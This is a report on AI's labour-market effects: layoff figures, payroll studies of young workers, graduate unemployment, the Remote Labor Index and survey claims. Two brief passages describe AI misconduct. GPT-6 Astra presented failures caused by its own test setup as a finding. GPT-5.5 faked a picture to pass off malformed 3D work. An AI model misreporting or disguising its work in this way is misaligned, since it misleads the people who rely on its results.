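Economists can also look for AI's effects without asking employers. They sort occupations by how many of their tasks AI can do, then compare employment in the more exposed occupations with the rest, before and after the technology spread. If the number of bookkeepers fell by 5% while the number of electricians fell by 2%, a weak economy could explain a fall in both, but AI might explain the extra three percentage points.

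The comparison works only if nothing else affects the two groups differently. Higher interest rates, for example, may hurt software companies more than hospitals, and software companies employ many people in jobs exposed to AI. Researchers who ignored this would attribute the effect of interest rates to AI. They can reduce the problem by comparing people in different occupations within the same industry or, better, within the same company.

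A rough version of this test with Challenger's industry figures gives no clear answer. Through November, announced cuts were up 16% in technology, 133% in insurance and 254% in financial technology, all industries in which AI can do much of the work. But they were down 63% in the media, where much of the work is writing, and through August they were down 49% at financial firms. They also rose 172% in transportation, largely because of UPS, and 163% in aerospace and defence. Industries are too broad for this test, and one large announcement can change an industry's total for the year.

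More careful studies have found limited effects. 中财网 summarises several as finding that AI has not caused mass unemployment so far, but that layoffs are relatively higher at large companies that adopt it and that people early in their careers are more affected. Anthropic's McCrory reached a similar conclusion.

### Jobs that disappear without a layoff

The strongest reply to people who doubt AI's effect is that a company can shrink by attrition without announcing anything. When Yotzov and colleagues asked British firms how they would make AI-related job reductions, the firms expected to make most of them by hiring less.

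The American job market at the end of 2026 looks much as it would if many employers were shrinking by not replacing people who leave. Employers shed 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Claims for unemployment benefits were very low at the same time, so the drop must have come from too little hiring rather than from layoffs.

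In September, employers announced plans to hire 90,787 people, the fewest for any September since 2011, and AI is only one possible reason. Andy Challenger blamed high energy costs, uncertainty about the war with Iran, rising interest rates and the possibility of much higher health care costs. The Federal Reserve had just raised rates for the first time in three years. Any of these pressures could make a company put off hiring, even if it had no use for AI.

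Hiring plans have also recovered somewhat and through November were 36% higher than a year earlier, though about 72% of the planned jobs were seasonal. Unemployment fell to 4% in the month employers shed 6,000 jobs. The low rate is somewhat reassuring, but it excludes people who have stopped looking for work and doesn't measure how many jobs companies would have created without AI.

### Whether earlier forecasts came true

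Yotzov and colleagues found that executives have a good record of predicting their companies' total employment. Insurers, however, were too optimistic about theirs in the year to January 2026. Neither result shows how well executives can predict the effect of AI alone.

Amodei warned of 10% to 20% unemployment within one to five years. Eighteen months later, the rate was 4%, but the five-year mark is still more than three years away.

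Employers seem to have been too gloomy about 2026. After announced job cuts were high in January, Andy Challenger said most of those plans were made at the end of 2025 and showed that employers were "less-than-optimistic" about the year ahead. January's total is still the highest of any month this year, and the total through November is the lowest since 2023.

The executives Mercer surveyed responded in September and October 2025, when that gloom was building. American employers announced 153,074 job cuts that October, almost three times as many as in September, and attributed 31,309 of them to AI. Most of the executives worked outside the United States, but many would have read about those cuts, and some may have expected the pace to continue.

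The finance chiefs surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues expected AI to reduce American employment by roughly 502,000 jobs in 2026. The job cuts that employers had attributed to AI by November equal 28% of that number, but this doesn't make the forecast wrong, because the finance chiefs were estimating the net change in employment, not announced cuts. To check the forecast, researchers would have to ask the same companies how AI changed their headcount in 2026.

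## Whether young and entry-level workers lose most

Several articles about Mercer's survey also said that workers aged 22 to 27 face the highest risk of losing their jobs to AI. Tom's Hardware's *Survey reveals that 99% of CEOs now expect AI-driven layoffs* attributes this finding to Mercer, and Tech.co wrote that Mercer's data "pinpoints those below the age of 27 as the most vulnerable". But the overview of Marsh's web report, where the 99% figure appears, has no result for this age group or for entry-level jobs. The claim could appear in the longer chapters or printable edition that Marsh also publishes, but it probably comes from a mix-up of two other sources.

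The other consultancy that Gizmodo credited with the finding about early-career cuts was almost certainly Oliver Wyman, whose survey asked about junior roles, not ages. Gizmodo's next paragraph described the worst job market for 22-to-27-year-olds since the depths of the pandemic, using the age range by which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York defines recent graduates. Merging the two paragraphs and crediting the result to Mercer would produce the claim in Tom's Hardware. *AI layoffs expected by 99% of executives*, in People Matters, repeated the ages and cited Tom's Hardware, so it doesn't independently confirm the claim.

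The claim could still be roughly right, and there is much better evidence on it than a survey of executives.

### Fewer beginners without layoffs

Beginners in office jobs often do work that someone could write instructions for, such as checking figures or fixing simple bugs. Three Stanford economists, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), suggest in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* that AI is good at replacing this "codified" knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and manuals. It is worse at replacing tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice, such as a sense of which client will object to a contract. A company that uses AI may therefore need fewer beginners but still need its experienced staff. Mercer's Ravin Jesuthasan told Bloomberg that companies want someone "who's actually done this before" (Swezey, 2026, *AI poised to tilt job market leverage toward older workers*).

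Suppose an accounting firm has 100 juniors, and each year 30% of them leave or are promoted. It normally hires 30 replacements. If software takes over enough of the checking that the firm hires only 20, it will have 90 juniors after one year and 83 after two, without dismissing anyone. The ten graduates it no longer hires each year lose out, because they have to look elsewhere, and they have no way of knowing that software was the reason.

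Young and entry-level workers can lose out even if total headcount doesn't fall. In Oliver Wyman's survey, 33% of CEOs were shifting their workforce towards mid-level roles and 45% were keeping headcount flat, according to *The CEO Agenda 2026* (Kreacic, Romeo and colleagues, 2026).

Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used a language model to classify the tasks in 9.4 million American job postings. They found that, on average, AI could speed up more of the work in senior jobs than in junior ones. If beginners are more vulnerable, it is probably because AI can finish their tasks without them, while senior people who use AI still have to judge the results.

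A hiring slowdown hurts young people most, whatever its cause, because they usually need to find a job, while older workers usually have one already. To attribute the losses to AI, researchers have to show that young people's employment fell more in the jobs AI can do than in other jobs.

### The payroll study

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to show this with records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at a fixed set of firms, tracked monthly from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could speed up. Software developers are in the most exposed group and cleaners are in the least.

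Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of 22-to-25-year-olds working in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%. In the other three groups it grew by about 10%. The study's main result compares the two:

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.19

Young people's employment in exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. About half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young people's jobs disappeared. Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds at the firms studied fell by only 2%, while employment of people aged 35 to 40 rose by 11%.

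The next table compares employment growth in the most exposed group of occupations with growth in the least exposed, using firms in the data since 2018. Each number is the difference in percentage points, first unadjusted and then after allowing for one other possible cause.

| Age | No adjustment | Interest rates | Working from home | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | -17.9 | -17.8 | -15.2 | -9.1 |
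| 26–30 | -4.8 | -6.2 | -6.6 | -4.5 |
| 31–34 | -1.4 | -3.6 | -4.3 | -1.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | -1.1 | +1.5 | +1.3 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | +2.5 | +2.1 | 0.0 |
| 50+ | -0.9 | -0.9 | -2.7 | -2.9 |

Only the first three numbers in the top row are clearly too large to be due to chance. The press misattributed the 22-to-27 claim, and its age range is also a little too wide, because the effect is much weaker from age 26.

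*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported a 13% relative decline in its first version, in August 2025, and 16% in November. Both figures were adjusted for changes at each firm. The economists have since dropped that adjustment from their headline result because it became sensitive to how they processed the data. On the simpler measure they now use, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

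The gap comes from hiring. The rate at which young people in exposed occupations left their jobs fell at least as much as in other occupations. Swezey's article wrongly reported that young workers in the most exposed fields were "16% more likely to lose their jobs", when most of the people behind that figure had never been hired into those jobs.

The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies requests to Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the AI. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, but not in those where they mostly work with the AI. The link between handing tasks over and falling employment weakens steadily with workers' age. Interest rates and remote work do not obviously explain that pattern. The fall was also steepest in the states that use Claude most, although those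 states may differ in other ways, such as having more technology companies.

### Other explanations

Many of the exposed occupations boomed early in the pandemic, when office work could continue from home and much other work couldn't. Young people's employment in the most exposed group rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed group by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that by November 2022 the fall had only reversed the 13-point rise, and that the other 17 points came afterwards. If the boom were the whole explanation, the fall should have stopped at the old level. This reply is good but incomplete, because a company that hired too many people in 2021 and 2022 may hire unusually few for several years.

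Technology companies did much of that hiring. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, reports in *Class of 2026* (2026) that technology employment grew sharply in the early 2020s and has softened since. But only about one in ten young graduates works in the industry, and the payroll results barely change when the Stanford economists leave out technology firms or computer occupations.

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that broader economic forces like this may explain the drop in entry-level hiring better than AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that adjusting for interest rates made almost no difference to their results, partly because the occupations that high rates hurt most, such as construction, are ones AI can't do. They concede that their measure comes from before 2020 and may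 not capture how the latest increases affected office work.

*You’re (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Tucker, gives interest rates a larger role. Using government records, Tucker finds that employment of 22-to-24-year-olds fell by 12% in the most exposed industries over ten quarters, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline. Hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, which fits an AI explanation, but few employers could have handed beginners' work to a chatbot within months. Some may have paused hiring because they expected AI to do that work later.

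Remote work may be another cause, because it makes beginners harder to train. The Daily Upside's *Don't Blame AI for Youth Unemployment* reports that New York Fed researchers attribute 64% of the rise in unemployment among graduates under 29 to remote work. These graduates' unemployment rate averaged 3.1% in the three years before the pandemic and 3.7% in 2022–2025, so remote work would explain about 0.4 points of the 0.6-point rise. The payroll study covers employment in particular occupations, so both results could be right. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a gap in jobs people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

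Education is the most serious problem for the AI explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap for the youngest workers halves. If they use firms in the data since 2021 instead of 2018, it shrinks from 19 points to 6, which could be due to chance. The pandemic disrupted schools and universities, so employers may have become less keen to hire new graduates.

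But adjusting for education could also remove part of AI's real effect. If AI replaces people who know what universities teach, it would do the most damage in occupations with the most graduates, and the adjustment would wrongly subtract that damage. The Stanford economists therefore treat the two estimates, about 9 and 18 points, as the ends of a range.

### Smaller effects in national data

The ADP sample contains too many large firms to represent the whole economy. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in ADP's payroll data but only 2 points in a large government survey. The results are very similar for professional, information and financial services, where both sources show a gap of more than 20 points, and differ most for education, health and public administration. Some young people may also have found work at small firms that don't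 use ADP.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, checked whether the recent pattern is unusual. They measured how much more young people's employment fell in exposed industries than in others, subtracted the same difference for older workers, and found a relative fall of about 16%. The same calculation gives falls of about 15% for the 2001 recession and its aftermath and 18% for 2008–2009, neither of which generative AI can have caused.

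In those recessions, however, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too. This time their employment seems to have held steady or grown slightly, and there has been no recession. "But it's clearly feeling like a recession for young college graduates," the Harvard economist Larry Katz said, according to Entrepreneur's *How Today’s Tough Job Market Could Haunt Recent Graduates for Years*. AI is a plausible cause of recession-sized damage outside a recession, though Meng and Chen conclude that they can't identify it as the cause from their data. One of their two estimates also falls to nearly zero when they average the data differently.

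Studies that identify which employers adopted AI provide more direct evidence, but their results are mixed. Meng and Chen cite one study that found slower junior hiring at American firms that adopted AI, and another that found no such effect on young workers in Denmark. French data on permanent contracts show less hiring and fewer terminations for young people in exposed jobs, a pattern similar to the American one.

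In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider whether AI is causing the changes and write, "We cannot yet answer that question definitively." AI probably explains some of the weakness in exposed entry-level jobs, but it could account for well under half of the 19%.

### The graduate job market in 2026

American graduates were finding work slightly more easily by the autumn. *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), a news report on New York Fed figures, puts unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27 at 5.2% in the third quarter, the lowest in more than a year. The rate was 5.6% in March 2026 and 3.6% in March 2019.

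Recent graduates used to have lower unemployment than the average worker and now have higher. *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker* (Olson, 2026) dates the reversal to early 2019, before the pandemic and ChatGPT. AI can't have started the reversal, but it may have widened the gap, which by mid-2026 was the largest on record.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when a new class was entering the job market and AI was in wider use at work. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 didn't spike compared with earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. The results were similar when the analysis included graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking for one.

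This is more compatible with the payroll study than it seems. Fairlie and Wu compared 2026 with the previous four years, so if AI had been reducing hiring since 2023, their baseline would already include part of the effect. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop also still counts as employed. Such moves would fit the payroll data, in which young people's employment grew in the less exposed occupations.

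In the third quarter, 42.5% of recent graduates with jobs were in occupations that typically don't require a degree. That share had risen slightly while unemployment fell. The hiring site ZipRecruiter found that 77% of recent graduates got a job within three months, up from 63% a year earlier. Its economist Nicole Bachaud warned that these could be fast food or delivery driving jobs (quoted in Axios, April). Some of these jobs may lead to better ones, and EPI reports that employment has grown in the occupations young graduates tend to fill.

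### Whether AI makes beginners more useful

AI could also increase demand for beginners. A new programmer with a good AI assistant can attempt work that once required years of experience, and costs less than a senior colleague. Meng and Chen cite earlier research in which AI tools raised the productivity of less experienced workers, and a study linking adoption of the AI assistant Copilot to more hiring of entry-level software engineers.

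Higher productivity doesn't guarantee more jobs, though. As with the insurer's claims clerks, job growth depends on whether cheaper work brings in enough extra business, which is more likely for software development than for handling customer complaints.

Some employers plan to hire more entry-level workers. IBM said in February that it planned to triple entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026 and rewrite its job descriptions for AI. In Oliver Wyman's survey, 24% of the CEOs whose companies were furthest ahead with AI planned to hire more juniors, and John Romeo, who runs the consultancy's research arm, said AI was "elevating the value of entry-level talent". But 17% of all the CEOs planned to give junior roles a larger place in their workforce, so the companies furthest ahead weren't very different from the rest.

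Job postings studied by Wang and colleagues suggest that employers are changing entry-level work as well as reducing it. From the third quarter of 2023, the work employers advertised became less exposed to AI. About 52% of this decline in exposure came from hiring for different jobs, and 39% from changing the tasks within similar jobs. Junior postings changed in both ways, while senior postings changed mainly because employers hired for different jobs. A junior analyst in 2026 may therefore have the same title as one in 2021 but spend less time on tasks AI can do, and a count of jobs by occupation would not show this.

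### Who will replace the experienced staff

Companies that stop hiring beginners may later run short of experienced people. Helen Leis of Oliver Wyman told Bloomberg that the mid-level staff who will manage AI agents "need to learn the company and the job" first. Junior accountants, for example, learn to recognize suspicious accounts by doing the dull work of checking figures.

The accounting firm in the earlier example might promote a third of each year's intake to manager after five years. If it cuts its intake from 30 to 20, it will have six or seven new managers instead of ten. The firm saves on salaries immediately, but the shortage of managers doesn't appear until about 2031, possibly under a different chief executive.

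The firm could then hire managers from its competitors. That works for one firm, but if most firms have cut junior hiring, they will be bidding for the same few people. Each firm also has a reason to let others do the training, because a junior it trains can leave for a rival.

Executives may also be counting on AI to do managers' work by 2031. If Amodei is right that AI could surpass people at nearly everything within a few years, companies will need few new managers, and training them now would waste money. But companies that kept hiring beginners will have managers that other companies want if AI is still good at codified tasks and poor at judgement in 2031.

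## Whether AI can do the work and whether cutting staff pays

When Mercer surveyed executives in September and October 2025, AI agents could complete almost no freelance projects to a professional standard. By November 2026, the best agent could complete about two in five. This makes the executives' forecast more technically plausible than when they made it. But it is much less clear that cutting staff saves companies money, because most jobs include work that AI can't yet do, and some employers have made cuts too early.

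### From 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months

The best evidence of this progress is the Remote Labor Index, a test developed by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) built it from 240 finished freelance projects, mostly bought from people who work through the platform Upwork. The projects include 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took more than 100 hours and cost over $10,000.

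An agent gets the client's brief and the files the freelancer started with, and has to produce the finished work by itself. Three people compare the result with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as the freelancer's, with no partial credit for work that falls just short.

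In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of 240 projects, or 2.5%. Freelancers had charged $1,720 for those six and about $144,000 for the whole set, so Manus mostly succeeded on cheap ones. About 18% of the agents' deliveries included corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, such as an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes.

The record had risen to 15.8% by early July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of that increase came from a better setup, which gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised its drafts. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for the model of that name. In the same table, its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%, so a company's results could depend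 heavily on which model it bought and when.

By a rough calculation, an increase in an agent's success rate from 2.5% to 41.3% could turn a loss of time for an employer into a large saving. Suppose a design studio has 100 projects that would each take a person ten hours. It lets an agent try every project first and spends 20 minutes checking each result, the maximum that Mazeika and colleagues suggested to their judges. The checks take 33 hours. If the agent succeeds on 2.5% of the projects, it saves 25 hours of work, so the studio loses 8 hours overall. At 41.3%, it saves 413 hours, and the studio gains 380 hours, more than a third of the time the projects would have taken without the agent.

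The studio's real gain could be smaller, because the judges could compare the agent's work with the freelancer's version and the studio couldn't. It could also be larger, because people can often repair failed work instead of starting again. The calculation assumes that agents do as well on long projects as on short ones, which is roughly what the Center for AI Safety found.

The studio can't safely hand the checking to AI as well. When the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it on older AI models, the judge accepted 17.9% of the work by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human judges accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and the 3D model itself was malformed. Spotting this required opening the 3D model in the right software, which AI judges don't do reliably. An employer that relies on AI to check AI's work may overestimate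 how many people it can do without.

AI isn't always cheaper either. The Center for AI Safety capped Fable 5's spending at $150 per project. If every project had reached that cap, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, more than the roughly $630 that the average freelancer charged. With the same budget and a success rate of 41.3%, the cost would be about $360, which would save money on the average project but not on the median one.

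### What the test leaves out of a job

Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve working with a client, such as tutoring, or in a team, such as project management. They also left out physical work and work whose results take time to appear. They concede that an agent could score 100% on their test and still do worse than people at the work it leaves out.

Those exclusions matter for Mercer's forecast because employees do a lot of that work. The claims clerks in the earlier example spend 12 of their 40 hours talking to claimants. A freelancer's brief also describes what the client wants, whereas an employee often has to find that out from several colleagues who disagree. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) says Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but points out that using a computer is only one task among many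 in most jobs.

In other ways the index makes AI look worse than it would in an ordinary office. Many of its projects involve design, video or 3D modelling, while AI was already relatively good at software, research and writing when the test began. The researchers also excluded back-end programming because their judges couldn't easily evaluate it on a website. Insurers and banks have far more documents to read than design work to do, so 41.3% could be too low for them.

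The research institute Epoch AI tested agents on work its own staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. But Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

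Epoch removed one task from the test, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Newer models have not changed the overall result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard.

Epoch's experience fits the example of the claims clerks, in which AI takes over tasks rather than whole jobs. AI can also change how much work there is to do. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that AI-related freelance projects had larger budgets and took more hours.

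### Executives' doubts about their own companies

In Mercer's survey, 99% of executives expected AI to reduce headcount, but only 32% thought their workforce could combine human and machine capabilities well. If the same executives answered both questions, at least two thirds expected AI to reduce headcount but did not say their workforce could combine the two well.

The share of executives who called their organisation well prepared fell from 65% in 2024 to 51%, perhaps because preparing for AI had become harder rather than because companies had become worse at using technology. In 2024 an executive might have felt prepared after buying chatbot subscriptions and offering a training course. By late 2025 AI companies were selling agents, which require a company to decide who checks the work and who is responsible for mistakes.

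The finding that 63% of executives favour work redesign supports Mercer's advice less strongly than it appears to. Marsh says these executives believe redesign is the people initiative that "will drive the greatest return", but it also says 57% of executives believe this about better HR analytics. The two figures add up to 120%, so executives must have been able to choose more than one initiative. The 63% put redesign among their top choices, and some of them may have expected a higher return from something else.

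Mercer also contrasts the executives with HR leaders, 46% of whom favoured redesign, and calls this an "alignment gap" in confidence about returns. However, the gap may partly reflect differences in the questions. The web report presents the HR leaders' answers as their priorities for 2026 and the executives' answers as the initiatives that will bring the best return. An HR leader could agree that redesign pays best and still give priority to hiring, perhaps because someone else is in charge of redesign.

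Neither figure shows that redesigning work pays better than cutting staff. The executives compared redesign with other initiatives for managing people, and the returns they gave were predictions.

### The claim that 95% of organisations get nothing

Marsh begins its case for redesign by saying MIT found that companies have invested $30 billion to $40 billion in generative AI and that 95% of organisations are getting zero return. The source is *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Project NANDA, an MIT group that develops infrastructure for AI agents. In the first half of 2025, the researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences.

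The 95% appears to come from what the paper reports about AI tools built for particular business tasks. Sixty percent of organisations had investigated such tools, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put a tool into use with a lasting effect on productivity or profit. Subtracting 5% from 100% gives the famous figure. But 80% of the organisations had never run a pilot, so the paper can't show that one had failed there. Among those that had, the success rate was

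5% / 20% = 25%

which is poor but much better than 5%. The paper also found that about 40% of organisations had deployed general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT. Employees may save time with these without the company seeing any effect in its accounts.

Critics of the paper objected to its small sample and its reliance on interviews instead of company accounts. They also thought it gave companies too little time to show a profit. A project that changes how an insurer handles claims could easily lose money in its first year and make money afterwards.

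Later evidence is mixed but less bleak. In a 2026 survey reported by De Lima and colleagues, respondents at organisations that invest in AI estimated that 46% of recent AI projects were on track to pay off within a year and that 37% were live and delivering value. These are the companies' own estimates, and they are shares of projects, whereas the 95% figure is a share of organisations. A company with ten projects could have four successful ones and still lose money on AI overall. Still, the estimates are hard to reconcile with a claim that almost no organisation gets anything from AI.

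Marsh uses the 95% to argue that AI pays only when companies redesign work around it. A simpler explanation for at least some of the poor returns is that AI wasn't good enough in early 2025. In the design studio example, an agent that succeeds on 2.5% of projects takes more time than it saves, and reorganising the studio wouldn't have helped much. Better models could make some of the same projects profitable without redesign. Redesign probably matters more as AI improves, because AI can free more time and the company has to decide how to use it.

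*The GenAI Divide* also found that companies that had saved money in back-office work had mostly done so by spending less on outsourcing firms and agencies, with little reduction in their own staff. Some of the jobs that AI removes may therefore be at a supplier, perhaps in another country, and the company that bought the AI would report no headcount reduction.

### Employers that changed their minds

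In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new voice bot was answering calls. The Finance Sector Union objected that the number of calls was rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phone. In August the bank admitted that it had been wrong to consider the jobs unnecessary, apologised to the employees and let them keep their jobs.

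Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and that Klarna was recruiting people again so that customers could always talk to a human. Many articles treated this as proof that replacing people with AI had failed.

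Yet Klarna kept the assistant, and its workforce continued to shrink, from about 5,500 employees in 2022 to about 2,900 by the autumn of 2025, mostly because it didn't replace people who left. Outside firms employed many of its customer service agents, so hiring more of them wouldn't necessarily have increased Klarna's own headcount. Klarna went too far in customer service, but its large overall reduction through attrition lasted.

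Both reversals were in customer service, where companies discover mistakes quickly because callers complain. A company that dismisses too many accountants or engineers may not notice the mistake for a year or two. Reversals are also more newsworthy than cuts that work as planned, but companies that quietly hire people back have no reason to announce it. Well-known cases therefore can't show how often employers regret replacing people.

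Overestimating what the software can do would be expensive for the insurer with 100 claims clerks. Suppose each clerk costs $60,000 a year, the software costs $200,000 a year, and a dismissed clerk gets six months' pay. The insurer expects the software to do the work of 20 clerks and dismisses 20 at the start of the year. In the table's second case, the software does the work of only ten, so the insurer immediately hires ten replacements, spending $15,000 on each for recruitment and training.

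| First-year savings and costs | Software does the work of 20 | Software does the work of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay saved | $1,200,000 | $600,000 |
| Software | -$200,000 | -$200,000 |
| Severance for 20 clerks | -$600,000 | -$600,000 |
| Ten replacements | $0 | -$150,000 |
| Result | +$400,000 | -$350,000 |

In the second case the software is still worth buying, since it saves $400,000 a year once the insurer has paid for its mistake. The insurer loses money in the first year because it dismissed people before it knew how well the software worked. If it had waited for clerks to leave, it would have saved less at first, but it could have stopped cutting jobs after ten had left, without paying severance. This is a good financial reason to prefer attrition when AI's abilities are uncertain, but a weaker one when few people leave or a company is too short of money to wait.

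The value of redeploying clerks is harder to estimate because it depends on what they do next. Moving ten clerks to the fraud department pays if they catch enough fraud to cover their wages. To find out whether companies generally do better by cutting or redeploying, researchers would need to follow similar companies that adopted the same AI tools but used the freed time differently. Just comparing profits would be misleading, because companies that cut staff are often already in trouble, while those that redeploy people can afford to keep them.

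### Fewer thriving employees and more worried ones

The share of employees in Mercer's survey who said they were thriving fell from 66% in 2024 to 44% in 2026, the lowest since Mercer introduced the measure in 2018. Marsh defines thriving as prospering in "health, wealth and career". Over the same two years, the share who worried about losing work to AI rose from 28% to 40%.

Marsh presents the fall in thriving as a threat to productivity and, in the same passage, describes the workforce as depleted and anxious about losing jobs to AI. Some press coverage went further and blamed the fall on fear of AI. But the two figures show only that one share fell while another rose, and prices, wages and the economic outlook, among other things, also changed over those two years. Since thriving includes wealth and health, an employee who struggles to pay the rent might stop thriving even without worrying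 about AI.

The sizes of the changes don't match either. The share of employees who were worried rose by 12 percentage points, while the share who were thriving fell by 22. Even if AI were the reason that all of the additional 12% had stopped thriving, something else would have to explain the other 10 points, unless people who were already worried in 2024 had become much more so. Not thriving could also increase worry, because someone who is exhausted, in debt or stuck in a bad job may find every threat to that job more frightening.

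Mercer could learn more by comparing worried employees with others of the same age, pay, occupation and country. If the worried ones were no less likely to be thriving, fear of AI would be a poor explanation for the fall. A much lower rate of thriving among them would make it a better explanation, but Mercer would still need to survey the same people again later to find out whether the worry came first.

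Marsh reports that 83% of employees think AI or automation will improve how their job gets done within two years. At least 23% must therefore hold that view and also count losing work to AI among their biggest concerns. It is reasonable to hold both views, because a tool that helps clerks work faster can also reduce the number of clerks needed.

Companies still can't ignore the fear, because it makes employees less willing to help redesign their work. According to Mercer, 62% of employees think leaders underestimate AI's emotional and psychological effects, while 19% of HR leaders take these effects into account when they introduce digital tools.

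A survey by the German software company SAP suggests that many employers give their staff little help with these changes. SAP published it in October 2026, and Fore (2026) covered it for Fortune in December in *$250 billion SAP surveyed over 4,000 workers and managers*. Of the employees surveyed, 88% said AI had already changed their jobs, but half of those changes had happened without proper guidance from their superiors. In its summary of the article, Fortune said half of staff had received no guidance at all, which is a stronger claim because an employee could have had good guidance on one change and none on the next.

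In the same survey, 72% of C-suite leaders said that most organisations claiming to transform work with AI were only automating existing jobs faster. The leaders were judging organisations in general and may have thought their own was an exception, so the finding may not confirm Mercer's argument. SAP also has a commercial interest similar to Mercer's, since it sells software that companies use to manage their staff and operations.

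SAP may soon face the same choice as its customers. Fore cites a Bloomberg report that the company is considering cutting at least 10,000 jobs, or at least 9% of its workforce, in an AI-driven restructuring. SAP said roles would change over time but it had made no decisions about further measures. Its revenue had just risen 13% from a year earlier, and its profits had risen by a similar percentage.
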